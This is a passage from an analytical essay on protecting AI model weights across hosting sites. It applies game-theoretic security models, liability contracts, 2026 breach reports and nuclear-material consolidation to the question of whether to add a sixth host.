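| Effort is free | The same group | 84% chose 7 at once, and 96% by the fifth round |
| Effort costs 10 cents again | The same group | 84% were at effort 1 within five rounds |
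| Effort costs 10 cents | Fixed pairs | 90% were at effort 7 within seven rounds |
| Effort costs 10 cents | A new partner each round | No clear trend |

The students understood the game, since nearly all of them chose 7 when it cost nothing. The difference between large groups and pairs makes sense because choosing 7 takes more trust in each person when the group is larger. To prefer 7 to the safe choice of 1, a student needs at least a 50% chance that everybody else will choose 7. With one partner, that means being at least 50% sure that the partner will choose 7. With fifteen others who choose independently, it means being more than 95% sure of each of them. For a group of five hosts, the figure would be 84%, and a sixth host would raise it to 87%.

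In the third row, the group had just spent several rounds at the top level, but it still fell to the bottom level once effort cost money again. A developer that pays for its hosts' security in the first year and then stops shouldn't count on them to maintain it.

In another set of games, students' earnings depended on their group's median effort instead of its minimum. According to Crawford, groups of nine almost always settled at their first-round median. One member's low effort can't move the median very far, so the others don't have to guard against it.

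Hosts are better placed than these students because there are fewer of them, they can talk to each other, and the developer can tell each one what the others have promised. The students stood to earn about $35 at most, and in the games that depended on the lowest effort, no group had between four and thirteen members, the sizes that matter most here. The experiment is better evidence about how hosts would behave without a coordinator than with one.

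### The weakest target

Grossklags and colleagues also invented a game in which the attacker takes the least protected target and leaves the others unharmed. For example, a criminal might want some machines for sending spam and not care whose they are. Each defender therefore only needs to be better protected than one other target.

If the attacker can always beat the least protected party, there is no stable set of choices. Everybody wants to be just above the lowest, so the lowest keeps moving. The parties can only choose at random, and some of the time they buy insurance and no protection, with probability

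1 − (c/pL)^(1/(N−1))

At the earlier prices, this is 20% for five hosts and 5% for twenty. As the group grows, more of them gamble on protection. Each of the five hosts bears an average cost of $4 million, or $20 million in total. A planner acting for all five would leave one host undefended, insure it for $4 million, and have the other four spend almost nothing, just enough to be better protected than it.

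Sacrificing one site is a poor strategy for a fleet, because that site holds the same weights as the others and the attacker gets them. The hosts' $20 million in security spending doesn't help the developer either. Every attack succeeds against one of the hosts, so the yearly chance of theft is 10% however much they spend.

The game may describe the hosts' own interests fairly well, though. If thieves take the weights from Birch, Alder's reputation is safe, and some of Birch's customers may move to Alder. Each host wants to be a little better than the worst and has no stake in the fleet as a whole. In a second version of the game, full protection does stop the attacker, and at these prices each host acting for itself would protect fully. But a planner acting for all the hosts together would still leave one unprotected, since insuring it costs $4 million and protecting all five costs $7.5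 million. A developer should be wary of letting its hosts agree among themselves on where to cut security spending.

Grossklags and colleagues point out that a planner could use a decoy system, built to attract attackers, instead of a real victim. A developer could set up a site that looks weak and holds fake weights. The site might also give early warning of what thieves are trying.

### Making the host pay for a theft

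A developer can try to change what its hosts have at stake through the contract. The simplest way is to charge a host for the losses it causes. Varian shows that under total effort, a fine equal to the other party's loss, imposed on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply, leads to the best level of effort. With the fine, host 1's payoff is

v1P − v2(1 − P) − c1x1

The printed paper has a plus sign before v2, which would reward the host for a failure. Varian's condition, (v1 + v2)P′ = c1, follows only if the sign is a minus. The same error appears in his later proof about negligence.

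Suppose a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and the contract makes Birch pay for thefts from its site. The chance of theft at which Birch stops adding effort depends heavily on the details:

| What Birch owes after a theft | Chance of theft at Birch's site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% |
| The full $5 billion | 0.06% |
| The full $5 billion, but the developer can trace only one theft in ten to Birch | 0.5% |
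| At most $200 million | 1% |
| At most $200 million, with one theft in ten traced | 2.5% |

Commercial contracts often cap liability, and even without a cap a company can't pay more than it has. Thefts of weights may also go unnoticed. The last row combines both problems, and the fine has almost no effect.

### Why a standard of care works better

Strict liability, the rule that a party pays for a failure however careful it was, creates a further problem under weakest link. The other party receives full compensation, so its payoff is v2 − c2x2 and it does best to make no effort. This is harmless under total effort, where the party with the lowest cost of effort should do all the work anyway, but under weakest link security fails unless everybody makes an effort. If Birch had to repay the developer for every theft from its site, the developer would have less reason to look after the administrator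 accounts that open Birch's machines.

Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which a party pays for the other's loss after a theft only if it fell short of a standard of due care. For Alder and Birch, the best joint level was 4.3 units each. If the contract sets that as the standard and Alder meets it, Birch will meet it too. Falling just short would save Birch almost nothing and expose it to a 1.3% chance of owing Alder $500 million, an average of $6.7 million a year. Neither has a reason to exceed the standard. Other equilibria remain, but Varian notes that the standard gives everybody an obvious level to settle on, which the students in the large groups lacked.

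Birch ends up about $0.8 million a year worse off than at its preferred 3.5 units, while Alder ends up about $4.3 million a year better off, so Alder or the developer may have to pay Birch to sign.

A standard also gives the developer something to check before a theft happens. The controls that Anthropic says it requires of its partners, such as audit logs and penetration tests, work like a standard of due care. The dispute over which insiders those controls covered shows why a standard has to specify which thieves it is meant to stop. Developers and cloud companies mostly keep their contracts confidential, so outsiders can't tell what a host owes if its security falls short, or whether the developer may withdraw its weights.

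The right to withdraw could be more effective than a fine because it doesn't depend on anybody discovering a theft. Suppose the developer requires Birch to reach a 1% risk, which takes 4.6 units, and Birch secretly stays at 3.5. It saves $3.3 million, but its expected losses from theft rise by $2 million, so it gains only $1.3 million. If Birch makes $20 million a year from the contract and would lose it if caught, an audit with a one-in-fifteen chance of catching it is enough to make this unprofitable.

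Birch has to believe that the developer would leave. A developer short of chips may need the site too much to close it over a failed audit, and a host that knows this can treat the standard as optional. Withdrawal also works only on copies that the developer still controls. The developer can refuse to release the key the next time a machine starts, but a host that intended to steal the weights might have already copied them.

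### Paying for the host's security

The developer could also pay part of the host's security costs. If it paid two thirds of Birch's, a unit would cost Birch $1 million instead of $3 million, and Birch would choose a 1% risk without any fine or threat. The subsidy would cost $9.2 million a year, while cutting the chance of theft from 3% to 1% is worth $100 million a year to a developer that would lose $5 billion in a theft.

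Setting a standard and paying Birch to accept it would be cheaper than the subsidy. Birch loses $1.3 million a year by going from 3.5 units to 4.6, so a payment slightly above that should be enough. The subsidy costs seven times as much because it also pays for the 3.5 units that Birch would have provided anyway.

Both methods depend on the developer seeing what the host does. The developer can count guards and read logs, but it can't easily tell whether the guards are alert or whether an engineer looked into an odd login. If the host is paid for what the developer can count, it may move its best people to that work and away from the rest.

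## Comparing the answers and deciding on the new site

There are so far ten different estimates for adding a sixth site to the same example fleet. The last two columns of this table give the risk that the new site adds, in percentage points a year.

| Model | Main assumption | Risk with five sites | Added by an equal site | Added by the weaker site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot across sites | A thief has to beat the safest site | 1.00% | 0 | 0 |
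| Weakest link, one attempt | The thief knows the worst site and tries only that one | 1.00% | 0 | 2.00 |
| The same, with unknown risks | The developer doesn't know which site is worst | 1.67% | 0.05 | 1.33 |
| Total effort, average | One attempt at a random site | 1.00% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Total effort, sum | The new site does a full share of the work on tools that protect every copy | 4.90% | −1.17 | 0.05 |
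| Every site tried | Attempts are independent | 4.90% | 0.95 | 2.85 |
| Every site tried, shared failure | A common system opens everything in 0.5% of years | 5.38% | 0.95 | 2.84 |
| Every site tried, one barrier | A barrier that fails 10% of the time protects all the copies | 0.49% | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Every site tried, fixed budget | Six sites share the money for five | 4.90% | 7.35 | 7.49 |
| Auction contest | The thief picks one site, and the developer has 50 times as much at stake | 5.00% | 1.00 | 3.00 |

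(In the last row each site has one layer, and "weaker" means that protection costs three times as much there.)

The largest gap, between 0.95 and 7.35, comes from the developer's budget. Thieves try every site in both cases, but in the second the developer has to cover the new site from its old budget. The gap between 0 and 0.95 depends on whether the new site gives somebody an attempt they would not otherwise have had. For the weaker site, the answers of 0.33 and 2.00 are both for a thief who tries once a year, and they differ only in whether the thief can tell which site is weak.

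Two rows can also agree by accident. An equal site adds 1.00 point in the auction row and 0.95 in the independent-attempts row, but if the developer had only 10 times as much at stake as the thief, the auction row would start at 25% and the site would add 5 points.

### Five questions that pick the model

A developer can find its row by answering five questions. The order matters, because an early answer can make the later ones unimportant.

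An attacker usually needs only one copy of model weights, so the developer should start from the rule that a theft at any site loses the model. The rule doesn't hold if the copy at the new site is useless by itself, for example because the key comes from a service elsewhere. The site then adds only a fraction of its own risk, as in the barrier row, and the developer should worry mainly about the key service.

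Thieves differ in whether they know the sites and how many they will try, so the developer can split the risk by type of thief. Suppose that 0.6 percentage points of each site's 1% risk come from its own staff, and the other 0.4 from a single outside group that makes one attempt a year at the least secure site. An equally secure sixth site brings new staff but no new outside attempt, so it adds 0.58 points instead of 0.95.

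Any item on the attack tree that would give an attacker access to several sites belongs in a separate term. To decide on the new site, the developer needs to know whether it makes this kind of shared failure more likely, perhaps by adding administrators whose accounts work at every site.

Setting aside money for the new site doesn't guarantee that the security budget grows with the number of sites. The people who secure the new site in its first months may come from the teams that look after the old sites, and the developer may take a year to replace them.

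If the host chooses its own effort, an inspection before the contract starts probably takes place when the site's security is at its best. A more realistic estimate is the risk at which the host would stop spending, unless the contract gives it a reason to spend more. For the invented host Birch, that risk was 3%.

### The calculation that suits most fleets

For most fleets, the answers lead to a combination of the models. A theft at any site is enough, a thief has to beat all the layers within a site, and a shared failure can open everything:

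R = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn)

Here c is again the chance of the shared failure, and each p is one site's own risk. When the numbers are small, the risk that a new site adds is roughly

q + (rise in c) + n × (rise in p at each old site)

where q is the new site's own risk. Suppose that q is 1%, that the new administrators raise c from 0.5% to 0.6%, and that each of the five old sites goes from 1% to 1.2% because it has lent experienced staff to the new one. The estimate is 1 + 0.1 + 1, or 2.1 points (1.98 exactly).

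There is a good case for a different choice, because the number of sites makes little difference to the most dangerous thieves. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-led a task force on the highest of RAND's five security levels, guessed that most leading developers were finishing the second level and moving into the third. Anthropic conceded in August 2026 that the best state hackers can still get through. A state that can get into any site it chooses will get the weights whether there are five sites or six, and if it works through the developer's own login system, it doesn't need to attack a site at all.

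Suppose c is 5% and each site's own risk is only 0.1%. The fleet's risk is then 5.47%, close to the 5.38% in the table, but a sixth site like the others adds 0.09 points instead of 0.95. Refusing the site would avoid very little risk, and the developer would do better to spend the money on the login system.

This argument works for outsiders who come through shared systems. It is much weaker for a new host's staff and managers, because they are more people with access to a copy. The choice therefore depends on how much of the risk comes from shared systems and how much from individual sites, and the record of 2026 gives a little evidence on that.

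### Where attackers got in during 2026

Four of seven intrusions and leaks at AI companies in 2026 involved a supplier. In October, Cathedral, a security startup, tested Anthropic under Anthropic's program for outside researchers. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral's AI agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT. They reached pay data, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says the agents never reached source code or model weights, and that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious the findings were.

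OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes a break-in that fits two models at once. In May, malicious code in a widely used open-source library infected two employees' devices, and the attackers copied login credentials from some of the company's code repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached its production systems or intellectual property. The company was already rolling out settings that would have blocked the download, but those two devices hadn't received them yet. The library was a shared failure, and the two devices were the weakest link. A newly opened site could easily be late to receive such protections too.

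The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the outsiders who used Claude Mythos in April got in on the day Anthropic announced the model's restricted release, by guessing its web address in a contractor's environment. One of them already had access through their work for a contractor, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. The fourth case is Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals broke in twice in October, the second time through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines.

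The case closest to a weak sixth site came in November. OpenRouter passes users' requests on to many companies that host models. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), attackers had been stealing prompts at three of them for months. The machines that answer a prompt also hold the weights, so somebody reading prompts may be close to the model, though prompts can also leak from logs. OpenRouter cut off the three hosts, but only after outside researchers had found the thefts.

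The other two cases began inside the companies. In March, Fortune (2026) found drafts about an unreleased Anthropic model in an unsecured data store. A forgotten backup might be exposed in the same way. Anthropic said the drafts didn't involve its core infrastructure or AI systems. In October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder behind a television in a conference room. OpenAI has no indication that the engineer took weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, Ifeng reported in November.

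In five of the seven cases, the company said or implied that the weights were out of reach. This provides only limited reassurance. Even if each incident had a 45% chance of reaching the weights, there would be a 5% chance that all five missed. Most of the intruders don't seem to have been looking for weights, and the assurances come from the companies themselves.

The cases are better evidence about how thieves get in. They suggest assigning a large share of the risk to suppliers and shared software, although companies probably notice and report an infected library more often than a bribed technician. The cases also bear on what thieves know, because a thief could learn from internal messages and meeting transcripts which sites hold the weights and which of those are behind on security. A developer therefore can't count on thieves choosing a site at random.

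### Getting numbers without a theft

A developer can pay outside testers to attack its sites, and it learns far more if they use the same techniques at every one. Suppose testers try 20 techniques at each of the five sites, and 10 of the 100 attempts succeed. Each site then fails 10% of the time, but that figure leaves out the most useful information, which is how often two sites fail the same test. There are 10 pairs of sites and 20 techniques, so there are 200 chances for this to happen:

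| | All ten successes use different techniques | Sites fail independently (expected) | Two techniques each work everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of sites that fail the same test | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Chance that a given technique works at some site | 50% | 41% | 10% |
| The same, with a similar sixth site | 60% | 47% | 10% |

A developer that finds about 20 pairs has a weakness shared across its sites, so a sixth site built the same way adds little risk. A developer that finds two or fewer pairs should treat its sites as separate targets.

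Tests can measure a layer much better than a whole site. If 20 attacks all fail, the developer can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below 14%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 failed attacks. So the testers should start some attacks behind the first layer, as if they had already beaten it, to measure the second layer separately. The developer can multiply the success rates for the two layers to estimate the rate for the whole site only if the layers don't tend to fail together, and the testers should run some full attacks to check this.

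Test results give the chance of theft if somebody attacks. Estimating the yearly chance of theft also requires the number of serious attacks a year, but each developer knows only about the attempts on itself that it notices. *AI Security Priorities* ranks better sharing of incident reports between developers and governments as its second most important proposal.

The second source of numbers is a count of the people at each site who could take a copy of the weights. Nobody knows the yearly chance that any one of them will steal the weights, but the developer can still compare sites. If the new site has 45 of these people and the others have 15 each, its insider risk is about three times that of each other site, whatever the rate per person. The result depends on who does the counting. In the dispute over Anthropic's hosts, estimates ranged from thousands of people to tens. Counting only authorized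 staff would also miss some of the people who could take a copy. According to the criminal complaint, the OpenAI engineer had no authority to enter the conference room.

Expert estimates can fill the remaining gaps, though some experts have incentives that could bias them. Thiergart called her figures informal, and she leads an effort to bring developers up to the highest level, so she has some reason to see the current state as poor. A host's own engineers have an incentive to see their site's security as good. *AI Security Priorities* ranks standards for top-tier attack testing second in cost-effectiveness, and three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such testing. The paper discloses this and says that Irregular's staff helped design the interviews behind the rankings. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias.

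How a developer combines the estimates matters as much. Suppose three experts put the new site's risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The median is 1%, but the average is 3.7%, which is the right number for calculating expected loss if all three experts are equally credible. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the most worried expert's estimate. To find out whom to trust, the developer can first ask each expert to predict something that can be checked within months, such as how many layers of security the next testers will beat.

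### Working the decision through

Suppose a theft would cost the developer $5 billion, as in the earlier examples, and a sixth site would earn it $80 million a year after ordinary costs. Each percentage point added to the yearly chance of theft costs $50 million a year on average, so the site is worth opening if it adds less than 1.6 points.

By this test, the equal site passes in nine of the ten rows of the first table. It fails only where six sites share the money for five, so before approving it the developer mainly needs to check the budget. The weaker site passes in five rows and fails in the other five, including the combination that suits most fleets. There the developer has four main choices (in millions of dollars a year):

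| Choice for the weaker site | Gain | Expected loss from theft | Other costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Admit it as it is | 80 | 142 | 0 | −62 |
| Admit it once its risk is down to 1% | 80 | 47 | 5 | 28 |
| Serve only a less capable model there | 35 | 11 | 0 | 24 |

In the table, refusing the new site adds no risk, but in practice it may. If the developer serves the extra users from the old sites instead, it may have to loosen those sites' limits on outgoing data, which raises the risk there.

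Admitting the site on conditions gives the best result, provided the host meets the conditions before the weights arrive. The developer would want the same tests it runs at the other sites, a key service that the host doesn't control, and no accounts that also give access to other sites. It would then need audits, because the host has a reason to let its security weaken again. If there is more than about a 30% chance that the site returns to 3%, the developer is better off refusing it.

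In this example, protecting the less capable model is worth $400 million, so losing it would do much less harm than losing the more capable one. But the two models must have different weights, which rules out a pair like Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The developer can also treat this choice as a trial, running the less capable model at the new site for a year and watching how the host behaves before deciding about the more capable one.

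A fifth choice is to close the weakest site. Suppose the tests show that one of the old sites has a 2% risk, and that a new site with a 1% risk could take over its users. Swapping them lowers the fleet's risk from 6.3% to 5.4%, which is worth about $48 million a year before the cost of moving. The developer then has to destroy the old site's copies and cancel its accounts, or it will still have six sites to protect.

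These answers depend on the size of the loss. If a thief could use the model to do $10 billion of harm to other people, and the developer counted that harm as its own, the limit would fall from 1.6 points to about 0.5, and even the equal site would fail. For a sufficiently dangerous model, the answer could be to have no such sites. Thiergart lists as an open question whether developers can serve users at all at the highest security level.

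The equal site is also a close call. It is no longer worthwhile if its true risk is 1.7% instead of 1%, and no record without thefts could show which figure is right. Since an error of that size would reverse the decision, a few million dollars is a small price for testing.

### Fewer sites for nuclear material

Governments have faced a similar choice with plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials that can make a nuclear bomb, and many have chosen fewer sites. After September 11, 2001, the US Department of Energy required its sites to withstand stronger attacks, which made each one more expensive to guard. It then moved the material out of some of them, removing the last large quantities from Sandia National Laboratories in 2008 and from Lawrence Livermore in 2012.

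The reasons are much the same as for weights. A site needs fences, vetted staff and round-the-clock guards even if it holds only a little. Closing one removes a target and frees money for the rest, which is the reverse of adding a site under a fixed budget.

The policy has reduced the number of countries that hold such material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram in 2012 and 22 in 2018. But nobody can show how many thefts this prevented, because known thefts were already rare.

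Having fewer sites also doesn't make the remaining ones safe. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the wall of the main US store of highly enriched uranium. The guards were used to false alarms, and a camera that could have shown the intruders had been broken for months.

An extra site is worse for a developer holding model weights than for a government holding uranium, because a thief who takes a little uranium doesn't have a bomb, whereas any copy of the weights is the whole model. But consolidation is harder for developers, because governments mostly store their material and a developer has to use its weights to earn anything. The easiest weights to consolidate are therefore backups, research copies and old versions.

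Research reactors are a better comparison for sites that serve users, because their operators need the fuel. Since the late 1970s, more than a hundred reactors and related plants have closed or switched to low-enriched uranium, which can't be made into a bomb without further enrichment. Those that switched kept working with fuel that was much less worth stealing. A weak site can do the same by serving only a smaller model.

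*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives another reason for consolidation. If AI chips are kept in fewer countries, fewer governments have to cooperate in monitoring them.

### Signs that the model was wrong

The developer can decide in advance what evidence would change its mind. In the example fleet, each site has an 18% yearly chance that exactly one of its layers fails. Three or more of the five sites should have such a failure in the same year only about once every 23 years. If that happens, it would suggest that the layers fail more often than the assumed 10% a year or that something is weakening several sites at once. Three years with no recorded failures should have a probability of about 5%, and might mean that some failures went unrecorded.

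Other signs point to particular assumptions:

- Testers beat several sites with one technique. The shared term is too small.
- Intruders probe every site in the same week. The calculations with a single attempt don't apply.
- Attacks move to the new site soon after it opens, or after the developer strengthens another. The thieves are choosing their targets.
- Patches arrive later at the old sites, or their night shifts go unfilled, in the months after the opening. The budget hasn't really grown.
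- The host's test results get worse after the first year. It is choosing its own effort, and the contract isn't changing its mind.
- Somebody finds a copy that wasn't on the list. The developer then has to redo the count before it trusts any of the percentages.
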